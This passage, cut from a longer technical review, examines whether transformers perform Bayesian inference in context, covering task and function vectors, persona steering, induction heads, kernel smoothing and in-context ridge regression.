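Even that correction has not been tested inside the network. When Yan and colleagues looked for face frequencies in the activations, they added 1/2 to each count by convention, although the correct value under the training prior is 1. If five of ten rolls are sixes, adding 1/2 gives an estimated frequency of 0.423 for sixes, and adding 1 gives 0.375. After fifty sixes in a hundred rolls, the estimates are 0.490 and 0.481. Because the difference is larger in short contexts, they would be better for testing which prior the network uses.

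A Bayesian account of both modes together would be more demanding. Suppose the three common dice each have a prior probability of 0.3, unfamiliar dice share the remaining 0.1, and the highest chance of a six on any common die is one half. The posterior probability of an unfamiliar die is about 10% after ten sixes in a row and about 87% after twenty, so an ideal predictor would switch modes somewhere in between. Yan and colleagues don't identify anything in their networks that controls this switch. If researchers found an activation that tracked the probability of an unfamiliar die and determined which mode the output followed, the Bayesian description would constrain the circuit much more than either formula does alone.

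### Longer memories and balanced brackets

The mixture formula assumes that the next prediction depends only on the task and the current token. Yan and colleagues relaxed this assumption with Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on the last several. With eight symbols and a memory of five steps, the task and current symbol left 77% of the variance unexplained, while the task and last five symbols left only 2%.

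Part of that improvement may be an artefact. There are 32,768 possible windows of five symbols, and if the sample was close to the 1,024 sequences per task that Yan and colleagues used elsewhere, most windows would occur once or not at all. A group containing a single activation has no unexplained variance. The posterior alignment result is more reliable, and the alignment was about equally good for memories of one, two and three steps.

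The bracket task has no such window, because the next bracket can depend on the whole string so far. One might expect the network to keep a count of unmatched opening brackets. Yan and colleagues found that this count left 58% to 84% of the variance in activations unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets seen so far left only 2% to 4%. From a two-dimensional projection of the last layer, a classifier could tell apart all 35 possible sequences of seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy. (They also report that at some positions the latent string and its last three planted brackets leave nearly all the variance unexplained. That is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 4%, since the string and the number of brackets so far determine the sequence.)

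Yan and colleagues conclude that no compact belief state forms, but computing the posterior may require keeping the whole sequence. The latent task is a particular string, and the posterior is spread over the training strings that begin with the brackets seen so far. For example, "(())" and "()()" both have no unmatched brackets, but no string begins with both. If training used all 16,796 possible strings equally often, the two beginnings would lead to the same predictions and the network could merge them. If it used only some of the strings, the predictions could differ, and the network would then need to keep the two beginnings distinct. The bracket task therefore shows a limit of describing activations as a mixture of a few task vectors, but it isn't evidence against a Bayesian description.

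### Pretrained models and personas

Nobody knows the exact posterior of a pretrained language model, so Yan and colleagues could only look for similar patterns. They tested 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12 ordinary word tasks, such as translating into French or giving the opposite, and on unnatural variants, such as spelling the answer backwards. In 11 models, task vectors explained 51% to 67% of the variance for the ordinary tasks at the best layer, and at most 12% for the unnatural ones. In the other model, Gemma-3-4B, they explained 41% for the unnatural tasks, but also 38% for ordinary prose that contained no task.

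In a test with five tasks, the weight on the correct task was about 0.95 after 20 examples. This is weak evidence of a posterior, because the task vectors are average activations after 20 examples, and new prompts of the same length would produce activations near them in any network that separates the tasks. The way the weights change as examples are added could reveal a posterior. After one example, the largest weight identified the task no better than chance, although a single pair such as "dog: chien" should make French translation by far the most likely of the five. Unless the measurement came before the first answer, the weights weren't behaving like a posterior at that point.

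These results are observational, but *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) provides some causal evidence from pretrained models. Removing the three attention heads in each layer that contributed most to recognising the task stopped the activations from aligning with the task directions, while removing three random heads had a negligible effect.

Yan and colleagues also tested personas, using the setting from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements typical of one of three personas, such as a psychopath, and asked it for another statement. The weight on the psychopathic persona rose steadily with the number of statements in the list.

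| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the correct persona | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The two ends of this curve again follow largely from the method, since the researchers defined the corners using lists of 128 statements and the weights at zero statements are equal by construction. Between the ends, the weight rises far too slowly for a posterior based on independent evidence. The first statement makes the correct persona about 4/3 times as probable as each of the others. Sixteen independent statements of that strength would give it a probability of 0.98, but the measured weight is 0.60. *Belief Dynamics* fits similar curves in the model's yes-or-no answers by assuming that evidence grows more slowly than the number of statements. This assumption describes the curve well, but Bayes' rule doesn't predict it for independent statements.

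Mixed lists are even clearer evidence against a posterior over the three personas. Yan and colleagues combined statements from the psychopathic persona with statements from one interested in science, 32 in all. The weight on the psychopathic persona rose almost in proportion to its share of the statements, with a correlation of 0.985. If a single persona wrote the whole list, 24 statements against 8 should be nearly conclusive, with odds of about 100 to 1 at the same strength of 4/3 per statement. A weight that follows the proportions looks more like an average of the statements. It could still be Bayesian if the model allows for one writer combining several personas and estimates the blend, but that is a different latent task from the one the researchers had in mind.

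## Task and function vectors in pretrained language models

Researchers have no exact posterior to compare with pretrained language models, but they can check whether the vectors that carry a task through the model have the general properties of a posterior. These vectors give clear examples more weight than ambiguous ones, as a posterior should. In other respects, they look more like averages of the examples than totals of the evidence.

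### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Two groups found at about the same time that a single vector can replace the examples in a prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer as the task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the residual stream at the arrow, in the same layer, with the task vector. The dummy query kept information about corn out of the vector, and the second prompt contained no examples for the later layers to use.

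On 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples, compared with 10–20% without the vector. Hendel and colleagues also kept the examples and injected the vector of a conflicting task. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

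Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they took the ten with the highest scores across tasks and added up their average outputs for a task to get its function vector.

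Adding this vector about a third of the way through GPT-J's layers raised the model's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% without examples, and from 39% to 91% with shuffled examples. These figures cover only queries that GPT-J answered correctly when given ten proper examples. In ordinary sentences where GPT-J had to say what a word means, adding the antonym vector raised how often it gave the word's antonym from 1.5% to 55%.

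### Why the vector looked like the inferred task

Hendel and colleagues described in-context learning as two steps. A learning algorithm turns the examples S into a vector θ(S), and a rule f applies that vector to the query x, so the prediction is f(x; θ(S)). They treated θ(S) as the parameter of one function, like the slope of a line. In Bayesian terms this is a point estimate, a single best guess at the latent task without information about the alternatives. In support of this view, vectors from different examples of the same task clustered together. When they mapped the vector for French-to-English translation to its nearest words, those words included "English", which did not appear in the prompt.

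*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) starts from a fully Bayesian reading, treating the model's prediction as the posterior predictive and the possible task vectors as the latent tasks. But each method it compares injects a single vector, which gives the prediction for that vector alone. The two predictions agree when the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one task. This should happen after ten examples of an easy task, so the early experiments couldn't distinguish a point estimate from a posterior. The difference is even harder to detect with function vectors, because Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts that the model had answered correctly.

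A single vector could still represent uncertainty through its position. In the small transformers that Yan and colleagues studied, activations lay between the vectors of several tasks, at distances that matched the posterior. To find out whether vectors in pretrained models do the same, researchers need prompts that leave some doubt about the task.

### Adding evidence and averaging it

Suppose the task is either A or B, and the examples are independent once the task is fixed. By Bayes' rule,

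log [P(A | Z) / P(B | Z)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σᵢ log [P(eᵢ | A) / P(eᵢ | B)],

where Z stands for all the examples and eᵢ for the i-th one. The order of the examples makes no difference to the sum. An example that fits both tasks equally well adds zero. Certainty grows on average as examples accumulate, although an untypical one can reduce it, and when the evidence is balanced, both tasks keep a substantial probability.

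Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, and each example favours A by 3 to 1. After one example, A has a probability of 0.75. After five, the odds are 3⁵ (243) to 1, and the probability is 0.996. An attention head doesn't naturally add up evidence this way, because its weights sum to one. If every example contributes a value of log 3, the weighted average is log 3 however many examples there are, and the probability stays at 0.75. The table also covers prompts in which some examples favour B by 3 to 1.

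| Examples for A | Examples for B | Probability of A from the sum | Probability of A from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.996 | 0.55 |

A point estimate would be A in all four rows. The average reflects disagreement among the examples, but not whether there are one, five or twenty-five of them.

### How examples combine in a real model

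Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each example contributes to the function vector of a single prompt, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. For each example, they let the last token attend only to that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector. They then looked for weights, one per position and shared across a batch of prompts, that would rebuild the full vector from the single-example vectors. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vectors and explained at least 87.5% of their variance. Injecting the rebuilt vectors recovered most of the full vectors' effect on accuracy.

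Part of this fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt each vector from the examples of a different prompt, the cosine was often still 0.80 to 0.85, and the fit often explained 70–80% of the variance. A prompt's own examples account for the improvement over these figures.

A weighted sum of vectors could correspond to either probability column in the table, depending on the size of the weights. If evidence added up, each of five examples would have a weight near 1. For country capitals, the reported weights are 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.18. They total 1.13, which looks like averaging, but Wang and colleagues normalised the weights before reporting them, so the total isn't firm evidence.

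They also tested a version of the model in which no example could draw on earlier ones. In that version, the heads that form the function vector usually attended more to later examples. In the intact model, much of this recency bias disappeared when prompts had ten examples. Even attention across ten examples would have an average position of 5.5. For country capitals, the average was 6.0 when the examples were isolated and 5.4 in the intact model. For translation into French, the bias remained in the intact model, with an average of 5.9.

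The order of the examples could matter even if attention is spread equally across them, because in the intact model an example's vector also depends on the examples before it. Order could also be irrelevant when attention is uneven, since a late example's vector could already contain the evidence from earlier ones. Shuffling the examples in one prompt and comparing the resulting vectors would be a more direct test.

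### Clear and ambiguous examples

Ambiguous examples show more directly whether the heads weigh evidence. In a prompt about the past tense, "let: let" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", so it should add nothing to the log-odds between those two tasks, whereas "make: made" rules out copying. Wang and colleagues built prompts of ten examples, only three of them unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the attention in the intact model but 32% when the examples were isolated from one another, close to the 30% they would get if attention were spread equally.

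This is the direction Bayes' rule requires, but a simpler rule could explain much of it. In four of the five ambiguous tasks, the ambiguous examples are the ones whose output repeats the input. A head that gave more weight to examples whose output differs from the input would pass the test without comparing tasks. The fifth task, English-to-Japanese translation, avoids this problem because its ambiguous answers are Japanese words that would also be correct in Chinese. Attention became more selective there too, though less so than in the other four.

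Wang and colleagues also analysed an idealised network with one attention head that must tell two tasks apart. In the best solution, clear examples of task A contribute a vector u and clear examples of task B contribute −u. The head gives no weight to ambiguous examples when a clear one is present. If every example is ambiguous, the prediction lies halfway between the two tasks' answers. Averaging is enough for Bayesian inference in this setting because one clear example identifies the task, so further examples add no information. Averaging is not enough when every example is weak evidence, as in the 3-to-1 case.

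Gemma's attention is less selective than the ideal head's. Suppose that ambiguous examples contribute a zero vector and that the probability of the right task rises linearly from 0.5 to 1 as the attention-weighted average moves from zero to u. With 61% of the attention on clear examples, that probability would be about 0.8, whereas Bayes' rule gives 1. Later layers would have to raise the probability to match Bayes' rule.

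### What could supply the missing strength

A head's attention weights sum to one across all tokens, including those outside the examples. Suppose a start marker with a value of zero always gets 20 times the weight of one example. After n examples, the head outputs n/(n + 20) times the examples' common value. This output at first grows almost in proportion to n. If later layers scale it so that one example gives odds of 3 to 1, five examples give odds of about 101 to 1. The corresponding probability is 0.990, close to the exact Bayesian value of 0.996.

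The evidence could also build up before it reaches the head. If each example's vector includes the evidence from all earlier examples, the vectors for five examples hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times log 3. Their average is 3 log 3, which gives odds of 27 to 1 and a probability of 0.964. A head that attended only to the last example would get 5 log 3, the exact answer. Alternatively, an MLP layer could combine the average with the number of examples, as in the coin example.

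Wang and colleagues tested how links between examples improve the function vector. They combined attention patterns from the intact model with value vectors from the model with isolated examples, and then did the reverse. On ambiguous tasks, the links helped through the attention patterns in 146 of 180 settings and through the value vectors in 56. This suggests that the links help more by changing which examples the model attends to than by adding information to the examples' value vectors.

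But the experiment barely measures the vectors' strength. Wang and colleagues scored each vector by its best accuracy over a range of layers and injection strengths, and for Gemma-2-2B they multiplied vectors by factors from 1 to 25. A weak vector and a strong one pointing in the same direction would get almost the same score.

### Better vectors from longer prompts

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors from prompts with up to 32 examples. In Gemma 3 models, vectors from longer prompts restored the task better on 12 of 14 simple tasks, and these gains roughly tracked the model's own improvement. Li and colleagues interpret this as the accumulation of evidence.

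Averaging could produce the same improvement. If each example contributes the task's direction plus unrelated noise of equal length, the average of n such vectors has a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + 1/n) with the task's direction. This similarity rises from 0.71 for one example to 0.91 for five, while the average's component along the task's direction stays the same size.

If this is what happens, vectors from longer prompts should also vary less and have somewhat smaller norms, because the noise cancels out. Li and colleagues found both trends in Gemma 3, but in some Qwen3 models the norms and variation tended to increase. Neither pattern is decisive, since a task vector of this kind contains everything in the residual stream at that position, including much that is unrelated to the task.

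The vectors worked only at certain tokens. Li and colleagues took activations from the formatting tokens in a prompt, such as "Q", "A" and the colons after them, and inserted each one at the matching position in a prompt without examples. On most tasks, only the activation from the colon just before the answer restored performance. Yet after one complete example, a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from the activation at any of these tokens, and its accuracy stayed high even among tasks that shared a vocabulary.

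The informational claim therefore holds at many positions where the model seems to make little use of the information. If a network carried one belief along the prompt and revised it after each example, we would expect to find a usable copy of that belief at every step. The finding is evidence against step-by-step updating, but it fits well with a model that computes the posterior afresh from the examples just before answering.

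### Tasks that one vector fails to carry

The two exceptions in Gemma 3 were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples, the task vectors restored less than half of the models' full-prompt accuracy. The models had evidently learned something from the examples that the vector didn't carry. This information may have been spread over several tokens or layers, or the later layers may have depended on intermediate results that the injection overwrote.

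*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) reports a similar gap in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. Vectors restored 80–90% of performance at finding the negating word in a sentence, but between 0 and 50% at identifying the part of the sentence that the word negates, even on sentences the models handled correctly with ten examples. Most versions of the second task also required longer answers, which may account for some of the difference.

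*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. If so, injecting it should work like giving the model a single example. Tasks that require mapping x to y and also y back to x are a more revealing test of this. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, one example with input x and output y lets the network learn only a map of the form W = yxᵀ, up to scale. This map sends every input to a multiple of y, so it can send y back to x only if x and y are multiples of each other, and the only solutions are y = x and y = −x.

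The paper also tested Llama-7B on prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model must switch the case of each letter. Accuracy was 100% with examples but 55% with a single task vector, although separate vectors for the two directions reached 91% and 99%. With the single vector, the model could find the right letter but often chose the wrong case.

"Switch the case" is a valid latent task, and a prompt with examples in both directions rules out both "make uppercase" and "make lowercase", so a posterior over the three tasks would put all its weight on switching. A vector that averages the examples would lie about halfway between the vectors for the two one-way tasks, which would explain an accuracy near 50%. The paper reports two exceptions, copying and giving antonyms, where a vector works in both directions. It attributes them to the solutions y = x and y = −x, but averaging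 also explains them, because examples in either direction show the same task.

### Format and query

The function vector for a relation such as "opposite of" depends on how the prompt presents the examples. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. A high cosine similarity between two function vectors is therefore weak evidence that they represent the same relation.

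The format of the prompts a vector came from also affected what it did. Opiełka and colleagues injected antonym vectors into a prompt that ended with "salty". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

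Opiełka and colleagues also found attention heads that encoded the relation more consistently across formats. In all four models tested, none of the five most consistent heads was among the five with the largest causal effect. Adding up the outputs of the consistent heads gave "concept vectors", which raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever the format of the original prompt. They conclude that abstract concepts exist in these models but differ from the representations that drive in-context learning.

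That is a good argument against equating a function vector with a concept, but a weaker one against equating it with a latent task. In Xie and colleagues' account, the latent task covers whatever shapes the next word, which can include language and format. For example, a prompt full of French answers is good evidence that the next answer will be French.

The best task vector can also depend on the query. Kwon and colleagues measured how far a model's predictions with a task vector diverged from its predictions with the full prompt, and found that smaller divergences generally went with higher accuracy. They then designed a method to reduce the divergence. A fitted matrix takes the state that a query produces without examples and estimates how the examples would change it, so each query gets its own vector. Average accuracy on eight classification benchmarks was 9.2% higher than with earlier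 methods. This suggests that one fixed vector leaves out part of what the examples contribute, although some of the gain may come from the extra unlabelled queries used to fit the matrix. Even a vector that reproduced the full prompt's predictions exactly would not show that those predictions were Bayesian.

### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats the examples in a prompt as evidence for a persona, and treats steering as a change in the persona's prior probability. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations. Here, the vector is the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. With N examples and a steering strength of m, the proposed formula is

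log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γN^(1−α),

where a, b, γ and α are fitted numbers.

If the exponent α is 0, the evidence is summed and every example adds the same amount, as in exact Bayesian updating on independent examples. If α is 1, the evidence is averaged and extra examples add nothing. With α at 0.5, five examples that each favour a task by 3 to 1 count as √5, or about 2.2, independent examples, and the probability of the task is 0.92. The paper's curves fall between the two extremes. An attention head that splits its attention between the examples and a start marker would give a curve of this general kind, and so would an ideal reasoner who knew that the examples weren't independent.

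In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula's predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not. Suppose the initial odds are 1 to 81, the first example multiplies them by 3, and α is 0.5. The odds are then even after 16 examples, or after 4 if steering multiplies the odds by 9.

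However, the additive form doesn't require beliefs inside the network. The log-odds between the answers "Yes" and "No" are the difference between two output scores. If the layers after the injection respond roughly linearly, any fixed vector shifts that difference by a fixed amount. A change in the prior and a fixed amount of extra evidence also have the same effect in the formula, because both add a constant. The formula works best on behaviour averaged over many prompts, and the paper doesn't settle how the network would carry out the inference.

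Steering vectors built from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors from single questions when the researchers scaled them to the same length. This complicates the idea that vectors accumulate evidence. Li and colleagues found that task vectors from longer prompts worked better, but they didn't equalise the vectors' lengths, and they overwrote activations instead of adding to them. The two results aren't directly comparable, but together they give a good reason to measure a vector's direction and strength separately.

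### Point estimate, posterior or neither

A single task or function vector in a pretrained model combines contributions from many examples and seems to fall between tasks when the examples suggest different ones. It is therefore probably not a point estimate, which would represent only one task. It is probably not a posterior either, because a posterior would weight the tasks by the total evidence, and none of these studies shows that the vectors do this.

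The vector is better described as a selective average of what the examples show, including their language and format. When a few clear examples are enough to identify an easy task, this average, the best guess and the posterior all lead to the same answer, which helps explain why one vector can replace a whole prompt. Later layers clearly use the vector, so it represents something about the task, but the representational claim about a posterior requires more than that.

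The network as a whole might still compute something close to a posterior, with the vector supplying the direction and another component the strength. Researchers could test this by extracting vectors from prompts with one, two, four and eight weakly informative examples and injecting them all at the same strength. They would then compare the resulting log-odds between two tasks' answers with those under the full prompts. If the log-odds rose steadily as examples were added to the full prompts but stayed flat across the corresponding vectors, the strength would have to come from outside the vector.

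## Simple circuits that reproduce Bayesian predictions

A network can come very close to the posterior predictive with a circuit that doesn't represent the probability of any task. One such circuit counts what followed earlier copies of the current symbol. Others average the answers to similar examples, or take a few steps towards the line that best fits the examples. Some of these circuits compute the Bayesian function exactly, while others only approximate it on typical data. It is harder to decide whether a circuit that counts represents the posterior, because in many textbook models the counts are the posterior's parameters.

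### Induction heads

An induction head is a two-layer attention circuit that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. For example, after "A B C A", it predicts B. Elhage and colleagues described the circuit in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues linked its appearance during training to a sharp improvement in in-context learning. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) points out that the evidence for this link was causal in small attention-only transformers but correlational in larger models.

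Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied a version of the induction head that predicts each symbol in proportion to how often it has followed the current one. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences from Markov chains, mostly with two or three symbols, using a new chain for each sequence. For each symbol, they drew the probabilities of the next symbol from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible set of probabilities equally likely. The latent task is the whole table of these probabilities.

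They also built the circuit by hand. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and copies the symbol there, so it holds both its own symbol and the preceding one. In the second layer, the query at the last position is the current symbol, and the keys are the copied symbols. The head therefore attends equally to every position that comes just after an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. It averages the symbols at those positions, which gives the frequency with which each symbol has followed the current one. In the sequence A B C A C B A, the last A attends to the first B and the second C, so the head's output is half B and half C.

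The trained two-layer networks came close to the Bayes-optimal loss, and their attention patterns matched this construction. One-layer networks did not reach that loss. During training, the two-layer networks spent a long period predicting from the overall frequency of each symbol, which is roughly what a Bayesian would do if they mistakenly assumed that successive symbols were independent.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* adds causal evidence from experiments that replaced the vector sent along one connection at a time with its average over many inputs and measured how much the prediction changed. In one phase of behaviour, the connections that mattered formed an induction head, although much of the information passed through an MLP layer that an induction head doesn't need. In another phase, they formed a qualitatively different circuit. Induction heads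 also extend to chains where the next symbol depends on several earlier ones. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are still enough for these chains, with two heads in the first layer and one in the second.

### Raw frequencies and posterior predictions

Suppose there are three symbols and the current one is A. So far, A has never followed A, B has followed it three times and C once. The second-layer head outputs the raw frequencies 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Under the uniform Dirichlet prior, the posterior predictive adds one to each count, as it did for coins and dice:

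(n_m + 1) / (n + 3),

where n_m is the number of times symbol m has followed A and n is the total. This gives 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

With ten times as many observations, the counts are 0, 30 and 10, and the posterior predictive is 1/43, 31/43 and 11/43, or about 0.02, 0.72 and 0.26, each within 0.03 of the raw frequency. A close match to the posterior predictive in long contexts is therefore little evidence that a network uses the prior, and short contexts are a much better test.

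However, a network trained on log loss can't just output the raw frequencies. After four observations, another A still has a probability of 1/7, and a predictor that gave it zero would have an infinite expected loss. A transformer's final softmax also takes logarithms of probabilities as input, not frequencies. Edelman and colleagues suggest replacing the logarithm with a linear function, and they report that this can come close to the Bayes-optimal loss. With a slope of 2, for example, the predicted probabilities are proportional to exp(2 × frequency), which gives 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23. But this rule gives the same probabilities after forty observations as after four if the frequencies are the same.

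### A prior in the start marker

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how the circuit can include the prior exactly. They add a start marker whose value is spread evenly over all the symbols. When the next symbol depends only on the current one, their circuit predicts symbol m with probability

(e^κ/V + e^β·n_m + o_m) / (e^κ + e^β·n + o).

Here V is the number of symbols, o_m is the number of times m has followed symbols other than the current one, and o is the sum of these counts over all m. The attention score is β for a match, κ for the start marker and zero for everything else.

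If β is very large, the non-matching positions have no influence. If the marker also has three times the weight of a match, it adds one to each of the three counts, and the circuit gives (n_m + 1)/(n + 3) for any sequence. The single-head coin predictor worked the same way, with a marker that had twice the weight of a flip.

Without a marker, the circuit can imitate the prior by attending weakly to positions that don't match. Suppose each of these has a quarter of the weight of a match, and the context contains 12 of them, four holding each symbol. They add one to each count, so the prediction is again 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. This agreement depends on the data. The prior treats the followers of different symbols as independent, so what followed B or C is no evidence about what follows A. If the 12 positions instead held four As, eight Bs and no Cs, the circuit would predict 1/7, 5/7 and 1/7, but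 the posterior predictive would stay the same.

The table compares the predictions for A, B and C. The longer context has ten times as many transitions of every kind.

| Predictor | After 4 transitions from A | After 40 transitions from A |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive, or a sharp head with a start marker | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 0.02, 0.72, 0.26 |
| Raw frequencies | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
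| Straight line with slope 2, then softmax | 0.14, 0.63, 0.23 | 0.14, 0.63, 0.23 |
| Weak attention to non-matches | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 |

Weak attention to non-matches imitates a prior whose influence stays constant, but a prior's influence should fade as evidence accumulates. D'Angelo and colleagues derive a value of β that rises with sequence length and roughly corrects this error.

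They then trained transformers on chains with five symbols in which the next symbol depended on the last two. Networks with a start marker attended to exact matches and the marker. Networks without one spread their attention over partial matches. Both came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. The prior and the posterior predictive were the same in both cases, so the start marker determined which mechanism training found.

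In a further experiment, contexts that ended in the same symbol tended to have similar followers, so partial matches were evidence. The trained networks used them even when they had a start marker. They also gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol than to one on the older symbol, as the structure of the prior suggests. Knowing the prior would have helped a researcher predict this feature of the circuit. The networks did much better than any fixed pseudo-count, but D'Angelo and colleagues didn't measure how close the networks came to the posterior predictive, which has no simple formula here.

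### Counting without attention

Mamba, a recurrent architecture, computes the same function in a different way. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) found in *From Markov to Laplace* that a single Mamba layer matched the posterior predictive on random Markov chains more closely than a two-layer transformer did, while a one-layer transformer failed to match it.

The essential part of Mamba was its convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. The network failed without it, but a simplified version that kept the convolution and dropped other parts did as well as the full model. If the next symbol depends on the last k symbols, the convolution has to span at least k + 1 tokens.

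Mamba updates its state H by

H_t = a_t·H_{t−1} + x_t·b_tᵀ,

where x_t and b_t are vectors computed from recent tokens and a_t controls how fast old information fades. If a_t is close to 1, x_t encodes the current symbol and b_t the previous one, each step adds one to the cell for that pair of symbols. The state is then a running table of transition counts. A transformer instead recounts the relevant transitions at every position. Both networks count, but only Mamba can carry its counts forward and revise them one observation at a time.

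### Attention as kernel smoothing

When the inputs are real numbers, exact matches hardly ever occur, so attention has to weight the examples by similarity. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. Given examples (x_i, y_i) and a query x, the Nadaraya–Watson estimate is

ŷ = Σ_i K(x, x_i)·y_i / Σ_j K(x, x_j),

where the kernel K is larger for inputs that are closer together. Softmax attention has this form with K(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k a key and d their number of dimensions, as *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains. If all the keys have the same length, this is equivalent to a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on distance. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes one difference from the classical method, which is that attention learns its measure of similarity from the outputs as well as the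 inputs.

*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) constructs a transformer that performs kernel regression exactly, and reports a strong correlation between attention scores and a Gaussian kernel for contexts of 8, 16 and 32 examples. There is also some evidence from large language models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models* describes work by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed these models' predictions from their attention weights with high accuracy.

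Kernel smoothing has a Bayesian description of its own. Assume that the query is a noisy copy of one of the stored inputs, that each is equally likely to be the original, and that the noise is Gaussian. The posterior probability that the query came from example i is then exactly its kernel weight, and the smoothed output is the posterior mean. But the hypotheses are the stored examples, not the functions that could have generated them. The bijection shortcut has the same feature, since its hypotheses are answers and not bijections. (*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) likewise writes softmax attention as a kernel estimate of a conditional distribution, in a paper about Bayesian averaging over models.)

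Repeated examples can distinguish a smoother from a predictor with a prior over functions. Suppose the noiseless output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and the query is x = 1. A smoother gives the two examples equal weight and predicts 0.5. If the prompt contains the second example three times, the smoother predicts 0.75, although the copies add no information. A Gaussian process, a standard prior over smooth functions, predicts 0.53 in both cases if its kernel is Gaussian with a width of 1.

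The width of a smoother's kernel still encodes part of what a prior would. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that training a single attention unit amounts to choosing this width based on the distribution of tasks. If every function in training is constant, the best width is infinite, and the unit averages all the outputs equally. The width therefore reflects an assumption about how quickly functions vary, but the unit never computes a posterior over them.

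### Ridge regression and gradient descent

For linear tasks, the Bayesian prediction has a simple formula. If the weights have a Gaussian prior with variance τ² and the outputs have Gaussian noise with variance σ², the posterior mean of the weights is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, with λ = σ²/τ²,

where the rows of X are the inputs and Y holds the outputs. This is ridge regression. In Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, the researchers compared the predictions of trained transformers with ridge regression at various values of λ. For every combination of noise and prior variance they tried, the value that fitted the network best was the Bayesian one.

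On tasks without noise, the predictions of one-layer networks were closest to those of a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. Least squares is the limit of the Bayesian answer as the noise goes to zero, so only the deepest networks made nearly Bayesian predictions.

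Akyürek and colleagues also probed the layers of a trained network for two quantities, XᵀY and the least-squares weights. The probes could recover XᵀY from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, and probes did worse on a control network whose problems always used the same weights. Finding XᵀY before the weights is consistent with both gradient descent and the closed-form solution, since both begin by computing XᵀY. The probe results therefore support the view that the network estimates weights, but they don't identify the method.

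von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, had more direct evidence about the method because they compared weights. They removed the softmax from attention, which leaves a linear layer. Starting from weights of zero, one gradient step with step size η gives w = η·Σ y_i·x_i, and the prediction for a query x is

w·x = η·Σ y_i·(x_i·x).

A linear attention head can compute the sum of the values y_i, each weighted by the dot product of the key x_i and the query x. After a simple rescaling, the weights of a trained one-layer network matched this construction. A network with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones also had the same loss.

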